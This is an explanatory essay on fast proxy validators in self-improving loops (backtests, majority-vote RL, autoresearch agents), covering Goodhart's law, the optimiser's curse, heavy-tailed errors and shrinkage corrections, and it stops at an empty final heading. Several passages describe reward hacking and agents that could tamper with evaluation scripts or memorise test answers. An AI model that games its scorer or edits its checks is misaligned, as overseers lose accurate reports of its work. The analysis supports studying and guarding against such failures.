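# Fast but False Validators in Self-Improving Systems

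## How a self-improving loop uses a validator

A self-improving system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its output and keeps the ones that score well. It may be a language model in training, a program that rewrites its own code, or a trading firm with a research team. In each round, the system proposes a candidate, such as a new answer, a new version of the code, or a new trading strategy. A validator, which is whatever does the scoring, assigns the candidate a number. The system keeps the candidate if that number passes a threshold or beats the best score so far, and otherwise discards it. The next round starts from the candidates it has kept.

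The target is the result people want from the loop. Observing it is usually slow or expensive, which is why the loop uses a validator. The validator's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target. A slow check observes the target itself, or something very close to it. The optimiser is the process that searches for high scores, and it can be a person, a search program or a training algorithm.

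When the proxy diverges from the target, such a system can raise its own score for months while getting worse at the job. A validator can mislead a much simpler loop than recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build ever better successors. *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay sceptical of that prospect, lists three requirements for it: a closed loop, gains that grow from round to round, and no friction to slow them.

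### Three loops

A trader who wants a strategy that will make money next year can't wait a year to judge each idea, so the trader runs a backtest, which simulates the strategy on past market data. The strategy might buy a share when its 20-day average price rises above its 100-day average. The trader changes the 20-day average to a 25-day average, runs the backtest again and keeps whichever version earned more. The backtest is the validator, live trading is the slow check, and the optimiser is the trader or a script that tries different settings.

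A language model can also supply its own validator. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without an answer key. For each question, the model produced 64 answers, and the most frequent one became the provisional label. A sampled answer then earned a majority-vote reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. The target is correctness, and the slow check is a comparison with gold labels, meaning trusted correct answers. Agreement with the majority is clearly a useful proxy, since one model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

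The third loop edits code. In autoresearch, a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent changes a training script, runs an experiment of about five minutes and checks the validation loss, a measure of the model's prediction error on data outside the training set. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent commits the change if the loss improved and rolls it back otherwise. The target is presumably a model that people find useful, but Interconnects describes a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive.

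Loops differ in how they decide whether to keep a change. *TDAD* (2026) describes a loop that improves a coding tool. Each change must first pass a set of unit tests, and then the tool attempts 5 to 25 software-repair problems. The loop also keeps changes that leave the score unchanged, so that the search can explore a little. It accepted four changes over 15 rounds.

The optimiser often also uses the score to decide what to try next. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent rewrites a single file of model code, logs the idea and scores of every attempt, and consults that log as it works. The validator's errors can therefore affect what the optimiser proposes next, as well as what the loop accepts.

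### Speed and the speed ratio

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's results correlate closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked against each other. An engineer can tell on the first day whether a check is fast and can run in parallel, but it is much harder to tell whether its results correlate with quality, because that requires slow checks.

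The speed ratio puts a number on the temptation. It is the number of fast scores obtainable in the time of one slow check. If a backtest takes one minute and the slow check is a year of live trading, the ratio is 365 × 24 × 60, or 525,600. An autoresearch loop with five-minute runs gets through 288 experiments a day, so if the slow check were a week's trial with users, the ratio would be 2,016. More machines raise the figure. Running slow checks side by side lowers it, though a firm that trades a hundred strategies live needs the capital to do so. (A slow check has errors of its own, too. A year's profit owes something to luck.)

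The ratio measures how many steps an optimiser can take before anything corrects it, not how good the fast score is. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of simulated play, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety and practical limits slow each iteration. The rules of chess decide who won, so the fast score is the target, and a program can take millions of steps without drifting from it. A driving simulator offers the same pace, but its score isn't guaranteed to match performance on real roads. The article also notes that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Compared with a one-minute simulation, that wait gives a ratio of about 31.5 million.

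### What reinforcement learning does

The majority-vote loop uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a model by rewarding its outputs. The model acts as a policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over possible completions (output texts) for a given prompt. The algorithm samples several answers to a prompt from the policy, and the validator gives each one a numerical reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward answers more probable. The algorithm then samples new answers from the updated policy and repeats the process.

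Zuo and colleagues write the update as θ ← θ + η∇E[r], where θ is the parameters, E[r] is the expected reward, ∇E[r] gives the direction in which that reward rises fastest, and η sets the step size.

In a toy case, a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, so A wins the vote and earns the reward. With a single adjustable parameter (the log-odds of A) and a step size of 1, one update raises the probability of A to about 0.66 and a second raises it to about 0.70. The updates are the same whether or not A is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the harmful case, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows over the rounds.

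Because training can carry a model a long way from where it started, researchers measure the drift. The usual measure is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up the results:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) · log[ new(x) / old(x) ]

Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.23 if the toy model moves from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.46 if it moves from the same starting point to 0.99 and 0.01.

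Many training runs penalize the model for drifting from a fixed reference model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) gives the standard objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a policy can otherwise drift towards text that earns a high reward but is poor or unnatural. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. Gaming is a broader term for raising a score in a way that does not serve the target, with or without intent. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved, so a model that learned to solve the problems can have the same KL divergence as one that learned to exploit the scorer.

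### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the problem before machine learning researchers did. In July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart presented a paper on UK monetary policy at a conference in Sydney. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

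The background was a policy failure. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned web post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, recounts how central banks in the early 1970s each tended to pick the measure of the money supply with the steadiest past relation to incomes, and hence to inflation, and then tried to steer it. By 1975 many such relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the very measures that the banks had picked. The post describes the law as a throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim at, not the result they want.)

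Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split the effect into four variants:

- Regressional: picking a high score also picks the error in that score, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: the search reaches cases so unusual that the old relation between score and target no longer holds.
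- Causal: an intervention on the score, or on something connected with it, breaks the link to the target, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: somebody with other goals exploits the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this division because "adversarial" covers too much and "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. But the central banks' experience may have been partly regressional. They chose the measure with the steadiest record, and part of a steady record is luck, so the measure could be expected to become less steady even if nobody had tried to control anything.

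### Three kinds of fault

To judge a validator, it is most useful to know how its error behaves when a system optimises against its score. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as M = G + normal(µ, σ²), where the measured score M is the goal G plus an error with average µ and spread σ. µ and σ describe two different faults, and the formula leaves out the worst one.

Random error, the σ, is unrelated to the candidate's own features. If each scoring draws it afresh, averaging helps, and a hundred scores cut the spread to a tenth. Under this model, a candidate with a high score is probably worse than it looks, but still better on average than one picked at random. Whether this holds depends on the shape of the error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When huge errors are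 more common, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, score and goal correlate negatively among the top scores. The size of the damage then depends on how many candidates the loop tries.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the errors of a pass/fail validator as random, with one rate for false positives (wrong answers that pass) and another for false negatives (right answers that fail). If 20% of wrong answers pass and 10% of right answers fail, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. Training still favors right answers, but more weakly than it would with a perfect validator. If the two error rates add up to more than 100%, training favors wrong answers instead. The model assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.

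Constant bias, µ, is an error that shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. For example, a backtest might leave out trading costs that take two percentage points a year from every strategy. The ranking of strategies does not change, so a loop that keeps whatever beats the previous best makes the same decisions it would have made with correct figures. In reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Constant bias does harm when the loop compares scores with a fixed threshold. A loop that keeps any strategy showing a profit would now accept one that loses a point a year after costs, because the backtest shows it gaining a point.

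Real trading costs vary between strategies. A strategy that trades a hundred times a day costs far more to run than one that trades twice a year, so a backtest that ignores costs overstates the returns of frequent trading most, and a search for high returns will move towards it. An optimiser can exploit this kind of error because the error depends on a feature of the candidate that the optimiser can increase. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model trained to predict quality may use length as a cue, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

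An average error rate is a poor measure of this fault. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the validator and outscores every candidate that doesn't. A search over ten candidates will almost certainly not include one, but a search over ten thousand almost certainly will, and will select it.

Majority voting can have both random error and seekable error at once. With 64 samples, a close vote can go either way by chance, and more samples would help. But the majority can also reflect what *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a systematic but incorrect bias, in which case more samples only make the wrong label more likely to win. Telling the two apart in advance is an open problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal framework for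 determining when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

Sometimes the scoring machinery itself is flawed. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. By 2026, builders of even quite small loops were taking precautions against such manipulation. *TDAD* makes its evaluation script read-only and checks the script's digital fingerprint, and *Agentic-imodels* prompts its agent not to memorise the test answers.

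An optimiser can also exploit random error when the validator reuses the same data. A backtest run twice on the same ten years of prices returns the same number, including any effect of luck, so averaging repeat runs doesn't reduce the error. A loop that scores thousands of candidates on those prices can end up favouring those that happen to suit chance movements in the data. *MAGNET* (2026), whose loop uses one evaluation set to find failures, choose between models and decide when to stop, warns of this risk and recommends using a separate hold-out set, which the optimiser never touches, for the final report.

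A validator's accuracy can also fall after it is measured. *Rehearse* (2026) studied a language model that judges which of two proposed changes will improve an autoresearch loop's metric, before the loop commits to a training run. On the pairs where the judge reached a firm verdict, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 56.9% as successful changes accumulated (guessing would score 50%), but it kept giving verdicts. One plausible reason is that the loop uses up the obvious improvements first, leaving the judge with harder pairs.

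## What picking the highest score does to a noisy measure

When a validator's only fault is random error, the highest-scoring candidate wins partly on merit and partly by luck. A short calculation separates the two.

Express each candidate's true value and its score in standard deviations above or below the average. Assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r, so that each follows a bell curve and a scatter plot of one against the other forms an ellipse. Then

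true value = r × score + remainder

The remainder averages zero and is independent of the score, so picking the highest score leaves it at zero on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore

r × e(N)

where N is the search size and e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a computer science paper that uses this result, credits it to David and Galambos. For a weak validator, with r = 0.1, it gives these figures:

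| Candidates scored (N) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.49 | 4.4 |

A longer search makes the winning score more misleading, but it also leads to a better choice. The top scorer among a thousand candidates appears to be 3.24 standard deviations above average when its true value is only 0.32 above. That is still better than a random pick, which would average zero. Ordinary noise alone therefore doesn't make choosing by a weak signal worse than choosing at random.

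The advantage holds only on average. At r = 0.1, the winner's true value varies almost as widely as a random candidate's. The winner of a thousand still has about a 37% chance of being below average, compared with 50% for a random pick.

Scoring more candidates also does little to make up for an inaccurate score. The expected maximum of N scores grows slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N, whereas the gain is proportional to r. Ten candidates scored at r = 0.2 yield 0.31, about as much as a thousand scored at r = 0.1. A perfect slow check on just two candidates yields 0.56, more than a million fast scores yield at r = 0.1. For example, a trader might have a backtest with r = 0.1, while a year of live trading would reveal a strategy's true value exactly. If the trader scored half a million strategies in that year and picked the best, the result would be worse, on average, than picking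 two at random, trading both live and keeping the better one.

The formula compares the winner with a random pick from the same candidates, but a loop can also keep the current version. Most changes to a system that already works may well make it worse. If the average proposal is 0.2 standard deviations below the current version, adopting the best-scoring of ten makes the system slightly worse, while adopting the best-scoring of a thousand improves it by 0.12 standard deviations.

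### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the inflation of the winner's score the optimizer's curse. In a 2006 paper of that name, Smith and Winkler consider someone choosing between several options using unbiased estimates, meaning that for any one option the errors would average zero over repeated studies. The estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study, when finding the true values would cost millions. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect to be disappointed on average.

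*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest case. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten options it averages 1.54, which matches the table because it is the same expected maximum, with r = 0. The best Sharpe ratio among trading strategies with no skill behind them rises with the number of strategies in the same way.

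The proof needs no bell curves. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(W) − true(W) ≥ estimate(W) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because B's true value is at least as high as W's, and the second because W's estimate is at least as high as B's. The last expression is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero, so the average of the first expression, the disappointment, can't be below zero. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. It also relates the curse to overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training data.

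The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the one with the highest estimate is the best 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, those figures are 92% and 0.21. The 2006 paper printed much smaller disappointments, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in its simulation that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*.

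Shared errors also weaken the tendency to overestimate the winner, because they act as a constant bias across the options. For example, a study that overestimates the oil in a field raises the estimated value of every plan for developing it. When two equally good options have estimates that are each equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both have the same error, that falls to 50%, and the winning estimate is right on average. Two versions of a training script that differ by one line, scored on the same data, probably share much of their error.

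### Shrinking the winner's score

An unbiased score is right on average over many scorings of one candidate. A loop needs to know something different, namely the average true value of the candidates that receive a given score. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to calculate that directly. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution for the true values before any scoring, combines it with the scores by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. With normal distributions the calculation reduces to

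adjusted value = m + b × (score − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m is the average of all candidates, τ is the spread of their true values, and s is the spread of the error. The score is in the same units as the target. Statisticians call b the shrinkage factor because it pulls each score towards the average.

At a correlation of 0.1, the error's spread is about ten times the spread of true values, and b is r², or 0.01. The winner of a thousand candidates scores 32.4τ above average. Multiplying by b reduces this to an expected true value 0.32τ above average, which agrees with the table. The correction doesn't include N. If the prior is right, a score of 32.4τ above average implies the same expected true value whether the loop tried one candidate or a thousand.

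*SAGE* (2026) applies this to a loop that improves a language model's prompts. Each cycle promotes the candidate with the largest observed gain and reports that gain as the cycle's effect, so the winner's curse affects every cycle. Because the noise was larger than the spread of true effects, the paper's correction shrank the reported gains substantially.

If all the scores are equally noisy and the candidates share one prior, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimated value but doesn't change the candidates' order. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which candidate wins. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. The largest of nine such errors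 averages about 12 coins, so if those nine boxes hold similar amounts, the one marked 60 is a worse bet than the one marked 50. In the example, all nine held 45 coins. The same problem arises when a loop has scored some candidates on five test problems and others on 25.

The difficulty is the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it is supposed to come from. A wrong prior can cause large errors. Someone who believed that true values were twice as spread out as they are would adjust the 32.4 to 1.26, which is four times too high. Companies that run many experiments can estimate a prior from past results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do this for Meta's A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of different versions of a product, and adjust the shrinkage to each experiment. They report less bias than with existing methods, but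 in an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) caution that Bayesian corrections may be especially sensitive to the prior when selection is involved.

A loop that logs every attempt could do something similar. The variance of its scores is the true variance plus the error variance, and it can estimate the error variance by scoring one candidate repeatedly on fresh data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction method depends on whether the aim is an accurate estimate for the winner or the smallest loss from picking the wrong candidate.

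### Correlation among the top scorers

An engineer might test a validator by scoring a sample of candidates whose true value is known and calculating the correlation. In the normal model, this correlation is enough to judge the validator, because the same straight line relates score to true value everywhere. Even so, the correlation is much lower among the candidates the loop might choose. An overall correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.54 within the top 1% of scores and 0.47 within the top 0.1%. This happens because the top scores lie close together, while the part of true value that the score doesn't capture varies as much as it does in the whole sample. As the selection tightens, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds this weak effect for normal errors.

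When scores and true values are not jointly normal, a high overall correlation can be almost useless for judging the top scorer. Suppose that half the programs a loop proposes crash, and that these have a score and a true value of zero. The other half average 10 on both, with a standard deviation of 1, but their scores are unrelated to their true values. The overall correlation is 0.98 because the validator reliably separates programs that crash from programs that run. Yet the top scorer is on average no better than any other program that runs.

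A simulation in *On Goodhart's law* has a similar result with a less obvious cause. It tested 100,000 settings of a simple recommendation algorithm, using a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how much past recommendations would change users' tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting with the highest measured score had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. The paper rightly presents this as an illustration, since the simulation uses only one invented user model. But it shows that a validator can have a correlation high enough to reassure most people checking it and still select a very poor setting.

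### When errors have heavy tails

So far, large errors have mostly been rare enough that true value still has some influence on which candidate wins. Suppose instead that a validator is perfect except for a fault in its data feed. The fault affects one candidate in a thousand at random and adds an enormous amount to its score. The amounts vary so widely that if the fault affects two candidates, their true values don't affect which one scores higher.

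The loop chooses the best candidate if the fault affects none of them, but effectively a random one if it affects any. The chosen candidate's expected true value is 1.52 standard deviations above average with ten candidates and 2.27 with a hundred. It falls to 1.19 with a thousand and is practically zero with ten thousand, because the fault then almost certainly affects at least one candidate.

Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Normal errors are light-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³ instead, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5.

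How much merit helps a candidate reach a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. If the bar is ten units above average, a candidate of average quality needs an error above 10 to clear it, and a candidate one unit better needs an error above 9. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better candidate is nearly 15,000 times as likely to clear the bar. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, the better candidate is only 1.37 times as likely. With the bar at 1,000, that ratio drops to 1.003, so merit has almost no effect and a candidate needs a huge error to clear the bar.

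Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give conditions under which the gain vanishes completely. They write the score as V + X, true value plus error, and keep only candidates that score at least t. As t rises, the average true value of the survivors returns to the average of all candidates if:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent errors sum to more than x approaches twice the chance that one of them alone exceeds x, so when the sum is huge, a single error almost always accounts for it.
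- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

They also prove an opposite result, in which the survivors' average true value rises without limit. This happens when the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite average and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. Exponential errors lie on the boundary between the two results. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *On Goodhart's law* finds that exponential errors make the gain level off without falling back.

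The distribution of true values also matters. If true values and errors both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers approaches 1. Hard selection is then very effective, because an extreme score almost always belongs to an extremely good candidate. This might describe a search for rare breakthroughs, if the validator never makes errors as large as the value of a breakthrough.

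With power-law errors and true values between 0 and 1, the winner's true value first rises as selection gets stricter, then drops back to the unselected average. *On Goodhart's law* gives a rough limit on how strict selection should be. If the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The correlation among the selected candidates can turn negative because a poor candidate needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and with power-law errors, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot.

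Little direct evidence shows whether real validators have light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score text for use in reinforcement learning. Most of their samples looked approximately normal, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme days may account for a backtest's result. Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that capped rewards give a trading agent no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

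Heavy-tailed error can erase the advantage of picking the highest score, but it can't make selection worse than a random pick if the error is independent of true value. For any given error, a candidate with a higher true value gets a higher score and is more likely to be picked. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the independence assumption implausible because it leaves out what amounts to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

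If a validator's errors depend on true value, light tails no longer guarantee that the winner's true value keeps rising as selection tightens. Kwa and colleagues construct a validator that is exact for very good and very bad candidates and noisy only for those within one standard deviation of average. Its errors are normal and average zero, yet a hard enough search selects middling candidates with lucky scores, and the winner's true value levels off at about one standard deviation above average. The paper gives that limit as zero, the average, but normal errors favour the best of the noisy candidates, which raises it to one. *On Goodhart's law* considers errors that average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but whose tails are heaviest for the worst candidates. The winner's expected true value then falls without limit as selection tightens.

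## When a weak signal is worse than no signal

Errors that are independent of a candidate's true value can make a validator useless, but they can't make the candidate it picks worse on average than a random one. Its picks are worse than random only if its errors favour bad candidates. Even then, whether the validator does harm depends on what the loop would have done without it.

### What "no signal" means

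A loop without a validator could pick a candidate at random, keep the version it already has, or wait for the slow check.

A random pick is usually the easiest baseline to beat. Most changes to a working system probably make it worse, so a validator can beat a random pick and still leave the system worse than it started.

Keeping the present version is the more useful comparison for most loops, because it is nearly always possible and costs little. (It costs more when the present version is losing value, as a trading strategy does when rivals copy it.)

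A perfect slow check on two candidates can be more useful than a million weak scores from a fast validator, but the loop may have to pause for a year to get the result. People don't have to choose between them, because they can use the fast scores to pick a shortlist for the slow check.

### The argument and a worked example

The case that a weak validator does harm rests on five premises:

- The score steers the search.
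- Somewhere among the possible candidates, a high score goes with a bad result.
- The search reaches those candidates.
- A fast validator gets the search there before a slow check can correct it.
- A good score displaces other checks that would have caught the problem.

A score steers the search in any loop that acts on it, but not when people only record it. Such a loop can pick a bad candidate even if the validator is slow and replaces no other checks. Speed and the loss of other checks affect how long the damage lasts.

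Suppose one candidate in a hundred is an exploit, meaning it scores high because of a flaw in the validator. Every exploit scores 5 and has a true value of −3. For all other candidates, score and true value are jointly normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

The score and the true value remain positively correlated overall despite the exploits. The average score is 0.05 and the average true value is −0.03. The average product of the two is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 15 = 0.345, so the covariance is 0.345 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.3465. The variances are 1.2375 for the score and 1.0791 for the true value. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives a correlation of 0.30.

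Now let the loop score N candidates and keep the best. With probability 0.99^N there is no exploit among them, and the winner's expected true value is 0.5 × e(N), where e(N) is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Otherwise an exploit wins, because an ordinary candidate scores above 5 only about once in 3.5 million tries. So

expected true value = 0.99^N × 0.5 × e(N) − 3 × (1 − 0.99^N)

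| Candidates scored (N) | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 1% | −0.03 |
| 7 | 7% | +0.43 |
| 10 | 10% | +0.41 |
| 30 | 26% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | −3.00 |

The winner's value peaks at seven candidates, drops below zero at 29 and falls below that of a random pick at 31. Someone who knew only the overall correlation and assumed normal distributions would expect the winner among a thousand candidates to be worth about +1.0. A trial sample of 50 candidates might not reveal the problem either, since it would include no exploit 61% of the time.

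The other baselines are harder to beat. If the current version has a true value of 0.5, the validator doesn't help at any search size, because its best result is 0.43. A perfect slow check on two random candidates also beats it, yielding about 0.55.

The result depends on the exploits being both bad and ranked at the top. If exploits scored 2 instead of 5, ordinary candidates would outscore them, the top scorer of a thousand would be worth +1.6, and a longer search would fix the problem. If exploits had a true value of 0, a long search would select a candidate no better or worse than average.

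Rarer exploits only delay the damage. If one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit, the best of a thousand has an expected value of +1.6, and that value doesn't fall below zero until the search passes 50,000 candidates. At one minute per backtest, the search reaches that point in a little over five weeks.

### Where score and target part

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, points out that whether an omission from a score matters depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. For example, a validator for code might not measure readability. The omission is harmless if the optimiser can change only numerical settings, because readability stays the same, whereas an optimiser that can rewrite the code may make it faster but harder to read.

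*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when optimizing an incomplete proxy is bound to end badly. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A machine changes the world to raise a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

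The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the machine raises revenue and engagement equally while lowering diversity and well-being equally, utility climbs to 20 as all four reach 5. It then declines, falling below 16 once revenue and engagement pass 7 and ending at 14.1 with no diversity or well-being left. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, and the user is better off than at the start for all but about the last 1% of that rise.

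The floor of zero limits the loss here. The paper's main theorem covers cases where the floor on an omitted attribute can be arbitrarily low. In those cases, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above it form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary, because without it the loss is no longer guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

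The theorem assumes that the machine raises the proxy as far as possible, but a loop that stops after 15 rounds may not come close. It also assumes that the machine can sacrifice attributes the proxy omits in order to raise the proxy. If the machine has to hold those attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. But it is hard to hold them constant when nobody has a list of them.

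A fixed test also can't measure how a system changes its surroundings once people use it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* argues that feedback from these changes could produce heavy-tailed gaps between test results and real performance, although it calls part of this discussion speculative.

### When the errors favour bad candidates

*On Goodhart's law* calls the effect weak when further selection on the score is useless and strong when it is harmful, and judges this largely by the correlation among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, put more weight on the goal's average value:

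| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not specified | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not specified | falls to its minimum |

The two definitions give different results for a bounded goal with independent power-law errors. The effect is strong under the older definition because the correlation among top scorers turns negative, but weak under the newer one because the average goal value only falls back to its level without selection.

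Majka and El-Mhamdi then let the error depend on the goal. Suppose the two are jointly normal, with variances a for the goal and b for the error, and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

The assumption that the goal varies more than the error guarantees that a + c, the covariance between score and goal, is positive. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative, and selecting high scores then lowers the goal. With normal distributions, a validator does worse than a random pick only if its scores are negatively correlated with the goal across all candidates, which a modest random sample would probably show.

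The other case is much harder to spot. The goal has an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Suppose the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The overall correlation between score and goal is then 0.65, which looks respectable, but the average goal among candidates that score above 100 is about one millionth. Only about one candidate in a million scores that high, so a small search would almost certainly miss the problem.

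A heavier tail does less damage in this model because a candidate doesn't have to be as bad to produce a large error. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average goal value above the same threshold is about one ten-thousandth.

Kwa and colleagues also study training with a KL penalty. They prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

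Suppose the reference model earns a reward above x with probability 1/x³, so a reward above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy that produces such rewards once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 because so few answers change. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by the same amount would take a divergence of at least 112.5.

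If true utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence hardly changes average utility. The reward can rise sharply while the model remains about as useful as the reference version. This holds even if the error depends on utility. By contrast, if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

The heavy-tailed result proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training more often ends with a large divergence. They also searched for text that one open reward model would overrate. A policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, with a divergence of 13.35. Heavy tails alone therefore seem a poor explanation for actual performance losses in training. Kwa and colleagues suspect these losses occur because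 errors and utility depend on each other.

### Speed and the interval between checks

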